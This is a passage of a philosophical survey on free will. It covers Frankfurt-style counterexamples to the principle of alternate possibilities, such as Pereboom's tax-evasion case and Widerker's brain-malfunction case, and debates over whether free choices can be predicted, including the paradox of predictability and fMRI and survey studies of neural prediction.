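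In Widerker's blushing example, Black knows from the blush that he can leave Jones alone. Cain calls such a sign a negative trigger, and a sign that activates the device a positive trigger. A negative trigger has to guarantee the decision, which is why Widerker could argue that it determines the decision. Joe's case needs only a positive trigger. The neuroscientist never receives a signal that he can stop monitoring Joe, because Joe might still become attentive until he decides.

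This is how Joe's case avoids Widerker's original argument. Joe's inattention when he decides guarantees that he is not then deciding to pay, but it doesn't guarantee that he decides to evade the tax, because he could instead have started thinking about his moral reasons. His inattention would determine his decision only if he had put off deciding until it was too late to become attentive.

Joe's decision, like the final position of Cain's atom, is not settled at any single earlier moment, because at each one he could still have become attentive. Cain thinks that this is all libertarians need, and that Kane's argument does not rule out Frankfurt cases of this kind. The neuroscientist can therefore be sure that Joe will decide to evade the tax, but not that he will do so unaided.

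### What Joe could have done instead

The main objection to Pereboom's case, made by both Moya and Lockie, is that Joe did have an alternative, because he could have attended to his moral reasons. Lockie argues that if "ought" implies "can", Joe was not obligated to decide to pay, because he could not decide that. He was obligated to consider his moral reasons, and we can blame him for not doing so. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is weaker than PAP, since it requires only that people be able to do what they ought to do. Frankfurt once accepted it while rejecting PAP.

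Pereboom replies that considering moral reasons is not the same as deciding to pay, so this alternative cannot explain why Joe is responsible for his decision. Timpe uses an example to show that not every alternative can explain responsibility. Kelvin decides to go jogging rather than stay in bed, and the only other thing that could have happened is that God struck him dead at that moment. He had an alternative, but it would be absurd to praise him for jogging on the ground that he might have been killed.

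Joe had a much better alternative than Kelvin. He could have voluntarily become attentive, which would have been a step towards doing right. The device would then have taken over, and nobody would have blamed him for the decision it produced. Lockie adds that Pereboom needs Joe's inattention to matter enough to make him blameworthy for his decision, but needs attention to matter too little to count as an alternative. This is a serious difficulty for Pereboom, even though on Lockie's answer Joe is to blame for inattention and not, strictly, for deciding to cheat.

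In Tax Evasion 3, Pereboom changes the case so that only self-interest could stop Joe, who would first have to imagine a fairly severe punishment vividly enough. This change has an advantage that Lockie doesn't acknowledge. Imagining a punishment is not a way of doing one's duty, so it seems odd to blame Joe for failing to do it. Lockie objects that if moral reasons cannot move Joe, he is not morally responsible, and if they can, he should have let them. Pereboom preferred Tax Evasion 3 in 2009 but returned to Tax Evasion 2 in 2012.

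### Deciding at a particular time

Carl Ginet, who is often credited alongside Kane and Widerker with the dilemma argument, objected that the controller cannot guarantee *when* Joe decides. David Palmer and Christopher Franklin each developed the objection in 2011. Suppose Joe decides at noon to evade the tax. He could instead have begun to think about his moral reasons at noon, and the device would have needed some time to respond, so he would have decided slightly later. According to Palmer, Joe is therefore responsible only for deciding at noon to evade the tax, which he could have avoided, and not for deciding to evade it at some time, which he could not.

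Hunt and Shabo reply with the example of an ordinary murder. Zeke hides in Chad's office, looks Chad in the eye for one second and decides to shoot him. If Zeke had waited two seconds, we would blame him for the same thing, deciding to shoot Chad. The exact time matters no more than where Zeke was standing or whether a car backfired outside, and nobody thinks he is responsible only for deciding to shoot *from behind the desk*.

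The timing of a decision does sometimes matter. In another of their examples, Martians will activate a chip in Patsy's brain that makes her decide to set off a bomb at a crowded event. She has a helmet that would delay the signal until the crowd had gone, but she doesn't put it on. Patsy may be responsible for deciding then rather than later, but she isn't responsible for deciding to set off the bomb, because the Martians made her decide to. Like Joe, she could have changed only the time of her decision, so Palmer has to treat the two alike, even though Joe decided on his own.

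Palmer could say that he limits Joe's responsibility because Joe could not have avoided anything more. But that assumes PAP, which Joe's case is supposed to test. Hunt and Shabo's reply seems to succeed, though it doesn't meet Lockie's objection, which concerns Joe's attention rather than timing. Mele and Robb's case avoids the timing objection, since their background process would produce Bob's decision at exactly the same time.

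### Fischer on determined choices

In 2010 Fischer returned to the other side of the dilemma and accepted that the sign determines the decision. Simply asserting that Jones is responsible would beg the question against libertarians. Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, explains that Fischer therefore tried to show something more limited: if determinism rules out responsibility, it isn't by removing alternatives. Fischer's argument runs roughly as follows:

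1. Assume that determinism does not by itself prevent Jones from choosing otherwise.
2. Black's readiness to intervene does not prevent it by itself either, since in an undetermined world Jones could show the expected sign and then begin to choose otherwise.
3. Together they do prevent it. Once Jones has shown the expected sign he will choose as Black wants, and if he had shown the other sign Black would have stopped him.
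4. Black's readiness to intervene is irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible.
5. So if Jones is not responsible, the reason is not that he has no alternative.

Fischer adds that he sees no other good reason to think determinism rules out responsibility. Black can predict the choice infallibly in this case, but only because it is determined.

Widerker and Goetz objected in 2013 that Fischer cannot show that Jones lacks an alternative without assuming that determinism removes it. The third step does seem to need this assumption. Jones *will* choose as Black wants after showing the sign, but this implies that he *cannot* choose otherwise only if determinism limits what people can do, a claim Fischer has set aside.

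The fourth step is also doubtful. It is appealing because Black does nothing to cause Jones's choice, but something can bear on responsibility for a choice without causing it. Suppose Jones has an irresistible desire to decide to break a promise. He tries as hard as he can to resist it, fails, and decides to break the promise. His effort does not cause the decision, and he would make the same one without it, but the effort is surely a reason not to blame him.

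Fischer could reply that Jones's effort is at least something Jones did, whereas he knows nothing about Black's device. That difference is relevant, but Fischer then needs a narrower principle to explain why an unnoticed device cannot matter. A defender of PAP will say the device matters because it removes Jones's alternative.

### A malfunction instead of a controller

After defending PAP for more than a decade, Widerker concluded that it was probably false. He changed his mind because of a case, which he published in 2006, that does not depend on anyone predicting the agent's choice. He had not come to think that a controller could predict an undetermined choice from a sign.

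Jones has promised to visit his uncle in hospital before a critical operation. On the way he meets Mary, whom he loved long ago and who is in town for only a few hours. If he spends them with her, he will miss visiting hours. Shortly after he begins to deliberate, a change in his brain removes a condition, N, that is causally necessary for deciding to keep the promise. Jones does not know this, and it does not affect his deliberation. He decides on his own to break the promise.

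Widerker calls such a case an IRR-situation, in which the circumstances make it impossible for a person to avoid an act but do nothing to bring it about. According to Janzen's *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case* (2015), Widerker thinks Jones is to blame because he would have broken the promise even if he had been able to keep it. N fails whichever way Jones is leaning, so the case doesn't require anyone to predict his decision.

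In *Frankfurt-Friendly Libertarianism* (2012), Widerker attributes PAP's appeal to another principle, that people are blameworthy only if it would be morally reasonable to expect them to have done something else. This is the thought behind his earlier W-defence. He now offers libertarians a replacement for it that lets them still hold that a responsible decision must be undetermined, while accepting that the person may have had no alternative.

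Moya objected that Jones could not respond to his reasons for visiting his uncle. Widerker answered that Jones could still reason about what to do, even if he could not make the decision his reasoning might have supported. Moya and Lockie then argued that this gives Jones an alternative. He could have reasoned towards visiting his uncle until the missing condition stopped him, and nobody would have blamed him for getting no further. Lockie added that if this reasoning is too slight to count as an alternative, it is hard to see how it can be enough to make Jones responsible.

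Janzen argues that the case is not an IRR-situation. Widerker's own argument from 1995 gives one reason to agree. If Jones has to decide one way or the other, like Fischer's voter, the absence of N is causally sufficient for his deciding to break the promise, and his decision is determined. But Widerker stipulates that the decision is neither determined nor caused. He therefore has to allow that Jones could have stayed undecided, which means Jones could have avoided the decision Widerker blames him for.

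Widerker can reply that staying undecided would have been no better morally, since Jones would still have missed visiting hours. That may be true if Jones merely dithers over coffee, but it is less clear if he stays undecided because he keeps trying to make himself go to the hospital. So the case challenges PAP without giving a clear example of an undetermined decision that Jones could not have avoided.

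### Guaranteeing a choice without predicting it

These cases make prediction less important than it was in Frankfurt's story. Frankfurt's Black has to be an excellent judge of people, while Mele and Robb's Black only has to start a process. Widerker's malfunction has no purpose. In the cases that still have a controller, he is certain of the outcome because of what he has done to the person's brain.

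Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose that in 1,000 cases exactly like Joe's, he would start attending to his moral reasons in 40, and would then decide to pay the tax in 20 of those. Without the device, he evades the tax in the other 980 cases, so a forecaster who always predicts evasion is right 98 per cent of the time. With the device, he decides to evade it in all 1,000.

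The neuroscientist knows no more about Joe than the forecaster does. He cannot tell which 20 of the 40 attentive Joes would have decided to pay, so he has to force all 40, including the 20 who would have cheated anyway. He also cannot tell beforehand whether Joe will be among the 960 who decide on their own, so if he always predicts that the device will stay idle, he should expect to be wrong 40 times in 1,000. His forecast that Joe will evade the tax cannot fail while the device is in place, but it would fail about 20 times in 1,000 without it.

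## Whether a free choice can be predicted at all

Most libertarians accept that free choices have probabilities, as Jones's vote did, so a well-informed forecaster can often predict them correctly. Amit Pundik (2019), in *Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?*, suspects that if free will exists, nobody can predict a free choice even roughly. The paradox of predictability is a different argument, about people and machines that do the opposite of any forecast shown to them. Some philosophers hoped it would show that freedom is possible even in a deterministic world.

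### What a justified forecast rests on

Pundik starts from the claim that inferring an unknown fact from a known one requires a causal generalisation. We can infer that a smoker is more likely than a non-smoker to get lung cancer because smoking causes it. A shared cause is also enough to justify a forecast. In another of his examples, people who drink Coca-Cola are more likely to get skin cancer, but only because living in a hot country leads to both.

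A correlation alone isn't enough to justify a prediction. Over several years, the number of people who drowned by falling into swimming pools rose and fell with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in, but nobody should use his films to forecast drownings. Statistical significance doesn't exclude such cases, because anyone who compares enough variables will find significant correlations by chance. Pundik thinks we can exclude them only by asking whether something causal, or very like it, explains the pattern.

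He allows an exception for picking at random from a group whose makeup we already know. If nine of the ten balls in a jar are blue, a ball picked at random from it has a 90 per cent chance of being blue, and being in the jar needn't cause anything. But to draw a conclusion about a different jar, we would have to suppose some real connection between jars and colours. Forecasts about people are usually like the second case, since we apply what we have seen in some cases to a new one.

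### The refusal to torture

Pundik argues against Robert Lockie, who also criticised Pereboom's tax evasion case. Lockie holds that a free person determines her own choices and that nothing outside her does. He agrees with Dennett that a man whose moral nature makes him unable to torture an innocent person for $10 refuses freely. Dennett takes the example to support compatibilism. Lockie disagrees because he thinks the man himself determines the refusal, rather than the distant past and the laws of nature.

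Pundik says he could walk into a class of 150 students he knows almost nothing about and predict that they wouldn't torture anyone for $10. Such a refusal is among the most predictable human choices. Pundik considers four things that might support the prediction and argues that Lockie can't use any of them.

On Lockie's view, a character that is distinct from the person can't cause a kind act, even though kind people are more likely to do kind things. He says that "persons, not their parts, determine choices". If some part of a person determined the choice, we would have to ask what determined that part, and Lockie wants to avoid this regress, which he finds in Hobbes.

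The students' reasons may support the forecast, since $10 is a weak reason to torture someone and there are very strong reasons not to. But Lockie holds that reasons don't cause actions, and that a person takes them into account and decides. If reasons have no causal power of their own, we can't base a causal generalisation on them.

Pundik then turns to objective probabilities, which are chances that would remain even if we knew everything about the present and the laws of nature. If the chance that a student would torture someone for $10 is close to zero, that could justify the forecast. Pundik suggests thinking of such a chance as a separate thing in the world that helps bring about the action. Lockie rules this out for free choices because he thinks a real source of randomness at the origin of our acts would leave less for us to determine. He accepts chance only in the sense that nothing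 outside the person determines what she does.

The remaining possibility is that the agent as a whole has chances of acting one way or the other. Pundik finds this plausible because he believes in agent causation, the view that a person can cause a choice in a way that doesn't reduce to one event causing another. But Lockie describes each person as unique, and if no external law governs free people, we can't learn how one will choose by observing others. Pundik concludes that even if these chances exist, nobody can know them. Lockie must therefore give up either the claim that the refusal is free or the claim that it is predictable.

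Pundik makes an exception for forecasts based on a person's earlier free choices. This would help Ruth's friend, who can draw on thirty years of her choices, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. By his premise, Ruth's past honesty is evidence about today only if it causes today's honesty or shares a cause with it. The natural shared cause is her character, but Pundik has just rejected Lockie's appeal to character.

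In *Free Will and Epistemology*, a review of Lockie's 2018 book of that name, Kearns objects to Lockie's theory of self-determination. He argues that if a person really determines her choice, she makes it in every possible world with the same laws and the same background, including her own state, so she couldn't have chosen otherwise. On that reading, anyone who knows her well enough should find the choice easy to predict. Kearns isn't sure he has understood what Lockie means by self-determination, partly because Lockie denies that it is agent causation.

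Lockie has apparently not answered Pundik. Lockie's *Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology* (2019) introduced the journal issue that contained Pundik's paper, but he had seen only the abstracts. He described Pundik's conclusion in one clause without disputing it and said he hoped to respond to the papers later. His university's publication list includes nothing by him after 2019, though it may be incomplete.

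### A known chance without a sufficient cause

A radium atom is a good test of Pundik's premise. Its decay is undetermined, but a forecast that it won't decay tomorrow is better justified than almost any forecast about a person. So a forecast doesn't need a sufficient cause, even if it always needs a causal generalisation.

Pundik agrees, and uses radioactive decay as an example of a forecast based on objective probability. He also treats the probability as a separate thing that acts, or that lets other causes act, which seems unnecessary. Physicists learn the half-life of radium by counting decays in large samples, and they can treat the chance of decay as a fact about what the atom is disposed to do. Similarly, Jones's 0.98 chance of voting in favour could be a fact about how strongly he is inclined to vote that way. A chance of that sort wouldn't reduce his control over his vote.

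Pundik would answer that nobody could know such a chance, because people are unique. People do differ from one another more than radium atoms do, but we can still learn about one person from others if they are alike in whatever matters to the choice. If his forecast about the 150 students is justified, they are alike in being horrified by torture. It is hard to see how this resemblance could make any of them unfree, unless what they share determines what each does.

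So Pundik's argument works much better against Lockie than against libertarians in general. Lockie denies that character, reasons or chances cause free choices, which leaves a forecaster little to base a prediction on. Libertarians who say that reasons cause choices without guaranteeing them, as in the example of Elena, can accept Pundik's premise and still expect good forecasts. The premise is harder to reconcile with Fischer's suggestion that non-causal facts about character could allow someone to know a decision in advance, since such facts would support no causal generalisation.

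### Predictive evidence in criminal trials

Pundik thinks that if free choices can't be predicted, this would explain why criminal courts treat two kinds of evidence differently. Courts readily hear evidence that a crime leaves behind, such as fingerprints or an eyewitness's memory. They are much more suspicious of predictive evidence, which suggests that someone was likely to commit the crime. Suppose a man is on trial for a crime involving an illegal gun, and the prosecution points out that such crimes are common in his neighbourhood. Most people would say that this is too weak to convict him and that the court shouldn't consider it at all.

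Legal scholars have often tried to find a flaw in the inference. Pundik replies that the same inference seems good enough when police or planners use it to forecast crime, so the explanation must have something to do with blame. He illustrates this with an example of two people exposed to radiation.

The radiation Richard was exposed to gives everyone it affects blotches on the skin and an irresistible urge to attack people. A hospital that sees his blotches can reasonably restrain him. But suppose a court uses the blotches as evidence that he committed an earlier attack. They show this only if the radiation made him do it, in which case he isn't to blame. The court would be convicting him as if he had acted freely, on evidence that assumes he didn't.

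The kind of radiation Stephen was exposed to always causes blotches, but it causes the urge to attack in only 80 per cent of people. If the radiation made Stephen attack someone, he isn't to blame, whether a hidden factor or pure chance put him among the 80 per cent. If it didn't, his blotches have no bearing on whether he is the attacker. Pundik concludes that the evidence either excuses Stephen or misleads the court, and he draws the same conclusion about crime rates.

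In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik formulates an unpredictability condition, according to which free actions have no probabilities at all, not even unknown ones. If someone drinks coffee almost every morning, this is predictable, so on this view it is probably unfree in the libertarian sense, even though nobody forces her to do it. Pundik mentions a variant by the legal scholar Sela, called "Tuesday Freedom", in which she drinks coffee from habit on most mornings and freely on a few. Forecasts are then based on the habitual mornings and give no information about the free ones.

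Pundik claims only that the condition would justify what courts do. He doesn't try to prove it true or claim that any statute or judgment adopts it. Even his limited claim is doubtful, because he treats causal influence as all or nothing: either the radiation made Stephen attack, or it had no bearing on what he did. He allows that a person may feel some reasons more strongly than others, but something could also make an act more tempting, and so more likely, while leaving the person able to resist. A neighbourhood where guns are easy to buy might affect its residents in this way.

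Pundik objects that a verdict is either guilty or not guilty, which leaves no room for partial influence. But a yes-or-no verdict can depend on something that comes in degrees, just as a pass mark divides candidates whose scores vary. On his view, a court that inferred from the local crime rate that the accused was more likely to be guilty would also have to acquit him because he wasn't free. Pundik accepts this strange consequence. Courts also don't exclude predictive evidence consistently. Britain and the United States both admit previous convictions for child molestation, which Pundik has to treat as a reason to criticise the law.

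### Choices that desires make nearly certain

Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, gives a different reason for doubting that very predictable people have the freedom libertarians want. He describes a person who is "virtually-Hume-free". Her desires cause her decisions, and at the moment of choice the probability of the option she takes is always at least 0.9999999. Some chance remains, but if she made 100 decisions a day, she could expect to go against the odds at most about once every 274 years.

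By the definition used here, none of the virtually-Hume-free person's choices is determined. They also clearly come from her, since they follow her desires. A common definition of libertarianism, which requires only that people have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism, doesn't explain what is missing. Balaguer therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which a person has libertarian freedom if at least some of her decisions are both undetermined and her own doing, and the lack of determination *helps* to make them her own doing. It doesn't help in this case, because her decisions would be at least as much hers without the tiny element of chance.

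Her predictability only suggests that chance would add nothing useful to her choice, and it doesn't disqualify her. Balaguer thinks chance does add something useful in what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for several options, can't tell which is best, and chooses while still torn. For example, Ralph hesitates between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders chocolate. If he had about a 0.5 chance of choosing each pie, and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought significantly influenced which one he took, then Ralph chose and nothing made him choose as he did. The lack of determination matters because it rules out hidden influences, such as an unconscious compulsion, that would have taken the choice away from him.

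A forecaster may be confident that Ralph will order one of the two pies, and even that the odds are equal, but she can only guess which one. If a hidden influence shifted the odds to 0.8 and 0.2, her forecasts would improve and, on Balaguer's view, Ralph would be only partly free. In these torn decisions, freedom and unpredictability go together. Balaguer concentrates on them because they give the clearest answer to the objection that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck, but he doesn't say that only torn decisions can be free.

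His example still raises a difficulty for libertarians, because Ruth isn't torn at all. They have to explain what the small chance that she keeps the money adds to her returning it. They might answer that she is responsible for her honesty because earlier choices, made when she was torn, formed her character.

Pundik also thinks that free actions come from torn decisions, but he denies that Ralph's chances are even, because he thinks Ralph's options have no probabilities at all. The difference would show up in a large enough record of choices. If 1,000 people were in exactly Ralph's position, Balaguer would expect about 500 to order chocolate, give or take 30, and about the same in the next 1,000. Under the unpredictability condition, we could not expect any particular number. If the proportion stayed steady from one group to the next, that would be evidence against the condition, unless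 Pundik replied that the steadiness proves the choices were unfree. He says something like this about coffee, but if he says it about every pattern, no record could be evidence against the condition.

### A program that defeats every forecast

The paradox of predictability doesn't depend on chance. It needs only a device that receives a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite, which takes two lines of code:

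```
read forecast        (0 or 1)
print 1 - forecast
```

The program prints 1 if the forecaster enters 0, and 0 if she enters 1. A correct forecast *P* would have to equal 1 − *P*, which is true only of ½, and the program doesn't accept ½. Neither perfect knowledge of the code nor a faster computer helps, because the program always runs after she has entered her forecast.

Michael Scriven and others argued over such cases in the 1960s and 1970s. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain them by distinguishing a forecaster who is part of the world from an imaginary observer outside it. In a deterministic world, the initial state and the laws fix both the forecast *P* and the action *A*. A correct forecast also requires that *P* = *A*. The two may happen to be equal, but nothing guarantees it, and with a contrary device they can't be. The outside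 observer's forecast, *P\**, isn't an event in the world, so it can take whatever value *A* has.

Suppose the forecaster decides to enter 0 whenever she can't find an answer that works. She can then work out that the program will print 1, and if she sealed that prediction in an envelope, it would be right. Everything that happens is determined and she can know all of it in advance, but she can't enter 1, because the program would then print 0.

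### Revealed and secret forecasts

The number in the envelope is a secret forecast, while the number she enters is a revealed one. A revealed forecast is one of the causes of what happens next, so whether it comes true depends on how the recipient responds. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist" mechanism that always does what the forecast says, so even a forecaster who knows nothing about the mechanism will be right every time.

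| Recipient | Revealed forecast | Secret forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Contrary program** | Always wrong | Right, if the forecaster knows what someone will enter |
| **Fatalist program** | Always right | Right, if the forecaster knows what someone will enter |
| **Ruth** | Nearly always right, unless being told changes her mind | Nearly always right |

To learn how well someone can predict a choice, we should look at forecasts that the chooser hasn't seen. Forecasts that the chooser has seen can fail repeatedly even if every choice was determined, and they can succeed repeatedly even if the forecaster understood nothing.

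Keeping a forecast secret doesn't always prevent the person it concerns from defeating it. In Scriven's version of the paradox, that person has the same information and powers of calculation as the forecaster, so he works out the forecast for himself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers answer that the information still implies what the person will do, even though a forecaster whose reasoning he can reproduce can't predict it correctly.

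The same trick fails against the outside observer. She always forecasts what the person does, so to defy her he would have to do the opposite of what he does. An infallible forecaster who tells people her forecasts is more restricted, since she can reveal only a forecast that will still be true once they have heard it. In the Gospels, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him, and Peter does. If Peter had been set on doing the opposite of whatever was forecast to him, no such forecast would have been possible.

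The controllers in Frankfurt cases don't reveal their forecasts, and Newcomb's predictor hides hers in an opaque box. The paradox therefore gives no reason to doubt that they could predict choices as the stories require, provided that the person choosing can't work out the forecast.

### Whether defying a forecast shows freedom

Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, imagines a philosopher who hopes to prove that he has free will. A computer simulates every molecule in his body and forecasts that he will go to the fridge in two minutes. He reads the forecast and, although he is hungry, stays at his desk and watches videos. Syrakos would like libertarianism to be true, but he denies that the philosopher's defiance would support it, because a device made of two light bulbs and some wiring can also do something other than what was forecast. The computer forecast what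 the philosopher would do without outside interference, and showing him the forecast was itself an interference.

Syrakos also rejects the hope that the paradox makes determinism less strict. In his example, the last domino in a row stays up if a heavy block is in the near slot and falls if the block is in the far slot. Someone has to forecast what the last domino will do by placing the block, using the near slot to mean "it will fall" and the far slot to mean "it will stand". A correct forecast would require the domino to fall with the block in the near slot or stand with it in the far slot, and the laws allow neither. On his account, the task is impossible because determinism leaves no freedom. He thinks recent writers were wrong to blame the forecaster's ignorance, or to suggest that the laws are flexible and depend on what we later decide.

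He adds that a computer can't fully predict itself, even if nothing tries to defy the prediction. Suppose it could simulate its own complete state at twice the speed of real time. After 5 seconds it would hold a description of its state at 10 seconds. That state would contain a description of its state at 20 seconds, and so on without end, and a finite memory can't hold them all. This rules out only complete forecasts. Ruth can still predict quite well that she will return the next overpayment, without simulating anything.

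Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability and freedom are different. The contrary program is unpredictable to anyone who has to show it the forecast, yet nobody thinks it has free will. Freedom doesn't require unpredictability either. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you are just as free even though the forecast fits your personality.

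Rummens and Cuypers do think the paradox may help compatibilists in a more modest way. People don't defy every forecast they hear, but they may defy one if they learn that the forecaster is using it to manipulate them, or learn from it that they have been acting on urges they don't want to have. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and point out that a person could have it even in a deterministic world. They suggest that it may be an essential part of free agency, but leave the argument for another occasion.

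A third line of code would give the program a simple version of this control by making it reverse the forecast only when some condition holds. If a person's version is worth more, it must be because of what her conditions are and how she came to have them. Someone who refuses to be manipulated because she values her independence is acting on a reason of her own, even if a friend who knows her well secretly predicted the refusal.

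## How people judge choosers whose choices are predicted

Neuroscientists have built a crude version of the monitor in Fischer's voting example. Psychologists and philosophers have asked ordinary people what they would think of someone whose every decision a perfect monitor could predict.

### Forecasting a button press

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) had people press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, while an fMRI scanner tracked their brain activity through changes in the blood. A screen showed a new letter every half-second, and after each press the subjects reported which letter had been showing when they consciously decided. In 88.6 per cent of cases they placed the decision within the second before the press.

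The researchers then trained a program to tell left presses from right ones by the pattern of activity in each part of the brain. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front, already carried some information about the choice 7 seconds before the subjects were aware of making it. Because the scanner's signal lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the true lead was up to 10 seconds. The early predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so a controller who relied on them would misjudge Jones about four times in ten.

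Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. Electrodes inside the brain seem to predict choices better than scanners do. Perez, Mukamel and colleagues, in *Preconscious Prediction of a Driver's Decision Using Intracranial Recordings*, recorded brain activity in six patients as they chose left or right turns in a driving simulator. The researchers predicted the turns with up to 82.4 per cent accuracy, using activity from as early as 5.5 seconds before the reported decision. Scientific American's *How Free Is Your Will?* describes researchers using recordings from single neurons to predict, 0.7 seconds ahead and with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether and when patients would decide to move.

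### Bias or determination

As with Jones's votes, the forecaster's record alone doesn't show whether the choices were determined. The early activity may only bias the choice, giving one button a 0.6 chance. Or the brain may fix every choice 7 seconds ahead, and the program gets 40% of them wrong because the scanner's picture is blurred.

World Science Scholars, a teaching site, suggests that the signal is a bias, which would explain why no study has reached 100 per cent accuracy. But imprecise measurement of a determined process would explain that equally well.

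More accurate forecasts would raise the minimum for how lopsided the chances are, but they can't show that one option had no chance at all. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, given everything up to that moment, no instrument can predict the choice correctly more than 60 per cent of the time in the long run. So if the figure of 82.4 per cent held up in a larger group, it would show that those drivers' choices were less evenly balanced than that, but the chances could still have been 0.85 and 0.15.

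A forecast made 7 seconds before a choice is also weak evidence about the last second. Something may settle the choice in between, or the person may be able to choose either option until the end. In a 2008 press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, the researchers said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these brain areas have prepared.

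The experiment does block one earlier libertarian reply. Benjamin Libet had found brain activity a few hundred milliseconds before people were aware of deciding to move. According to *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, that activity might help to bring about a torn decision without favouring either option. This reply does not work for the activity that Soon's group found, because that activity correlates with one button rather than the other. The paper argues that the newer finding still gives no good reason to think that torn decisions are determined, which seems right for a signal this weak. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* likewise denies that forecasts that are about 60 per cent accurate would undermine conscious free will.

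The task also leaves out most of what makes people predictable in ordinary life. Nobody has much reason to prefer the left button, so the forecaster has only brain activity to predict from. Ruth's friend predicts her choices far better without a scanner, because he knows what she cares about.

### Jill and the perfect scanner

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested some scientists' claim that perfect prediction from brain activity would overturn the ordinary idea of free will. In the first of three experiments, people read about a future scanner that allows perfect prediction of everything a person decides. Most still attributed free will and responsibility to the person, unless the scientists in the story could also manipulate her. The results changed little when the second experiment emphasised that the mind is physical and the third replaced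 the scanner with mindreaders.

Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, give detailed figures for a story of this kind. A woman called Jill wears a scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions before she is aware of them, including her votes for President and Governor, but they can't change anything in her brain. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too. In the story they never show her a forecast, so unlike the contrary program, she has no prediction to reverse.

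The researchers gave this story to 147 students at Georgia State University and analysed the answers of the 122 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists could also alter Jill's decisions without her noticing, and sometimes did.

| What the neuroscientists did | Did Jill have free will? | Was she responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted her vote and had no power to alter it** | 91% said yes | 90.2% said yes |
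| **Had the power to alter her vote, but left it alone** | 74.3% said yes | 83.2% said yes |
| **Altered her vote** | 80.2% said no | 74.3% said no |

The middle row resembles a Frankfurt case, although the story doesn't say that the neuroscientists would have stepped in if Jill had leaned the other way. Their unused power lowered agreement that she had free will by about 17 points, but lowered agreement that she was responsible by only 7. Different people answered the two versions, so the comparison is rough. Still, most people seem to share Frankfurt's intuition that a chooser is still responsible if the controller does nothing.

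To explain the results, Nahmias and Thompson propose that people withdraw responsibility when they believe something caused an act without the person's reasons playing any part. Only 21.4 per cent of those who read the first version thought Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did, compared with 59.4 per cent when the neuroscientists altered her vote. Among readers of the first version, answers about whether reasons still mattered correlated strongly with answers about free will and responsibility (r = 0.59).

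By contrast, believing that brain states caused the decisions made little difference. About two-thirds of people agreed that the technology would show this, and those who did were no more likely than the rest to deny that Jill was free.

### Whether people believed the forecast

People may call Jill free because they think a perfectly predicted choice can still be free, or because they don't really accept that the prediction is perfect. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) suspected the second reason. They thought people who believe human choices are undetermined would apply this belief to the story, even where it contradicts what they have just read. They call this intrusion.

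In their first experiment, the researchers reused the two versions from the 2014 study word for word and analysed the answers of 102 people. Of those who read the version with prediction only, 94 per cent called Jill's vote free. Nobody called it free in the version where the neuroscientists manipulated her. The researchers then asked whether Jill could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity had occurred. Among those who had called her free, 69 per cent said she could, 84 per cent said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision, and 60 per cent gave such an answer to all three questions of this kind.

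Rose and colleagues count these answers as misreadings because they think a forecast with 100 per cent accuracy implies that Jill could not have done otherwise. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster with a perfect record could still be wrong. A participant can believe without contradiction that Jill could have voted differently but never would. Or the participant may be using "could" in the compatibilists' conditional sense.

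The fifth experiment makes the compatibilist reading less likely. It used a simpler story in which Jill presses a button with her left hand, just as the scientists predicted. The 68 participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. Agreement averaged 5.23 when the scientists only predicted the press and 3.12 when they caused it. The statement uses "could" in nearly the libertarian sense, which holds the state of the brain fixed. Agreeing with it is still strictly consistent with the predictions always being right, though few participants can have had that distinction in mind.

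Another result counts against the intrusion theory. In the third experiment, which also used the button story, 97 per cent of those who read about prediction alone said that Jill chose freely. But only 24 per cent of them said that she could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred, so about three-quarters called the choice free while denying that she had an alternative at that point. When asked about the moment Jill became aware of her decision, however, 62 per cent said that she could have changed her mind.

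In the last experiment's story, the universe restarts just before Jill decides, with everything the same. Among participants who read only about prediction, 69 per cent gave her some chance of using either hand this time. Rose and colleagues accept that this answer adds to the story without contradicting it. Chance could occur before the brain activity that the scientists read, much as Fischer put chance before Jones's judgment.

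### The same forecast about a robot

*Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020) used two stories that leave less room for interpretation. In one, a supercomputer has the laws of nature and a complete description of the world twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born. It deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In the other, the universe repeatedly restarts from the same conditions, and everything must happen the same way each time. When researchers first used the supercomputer story in 2005, 76 per cent of participants said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will.

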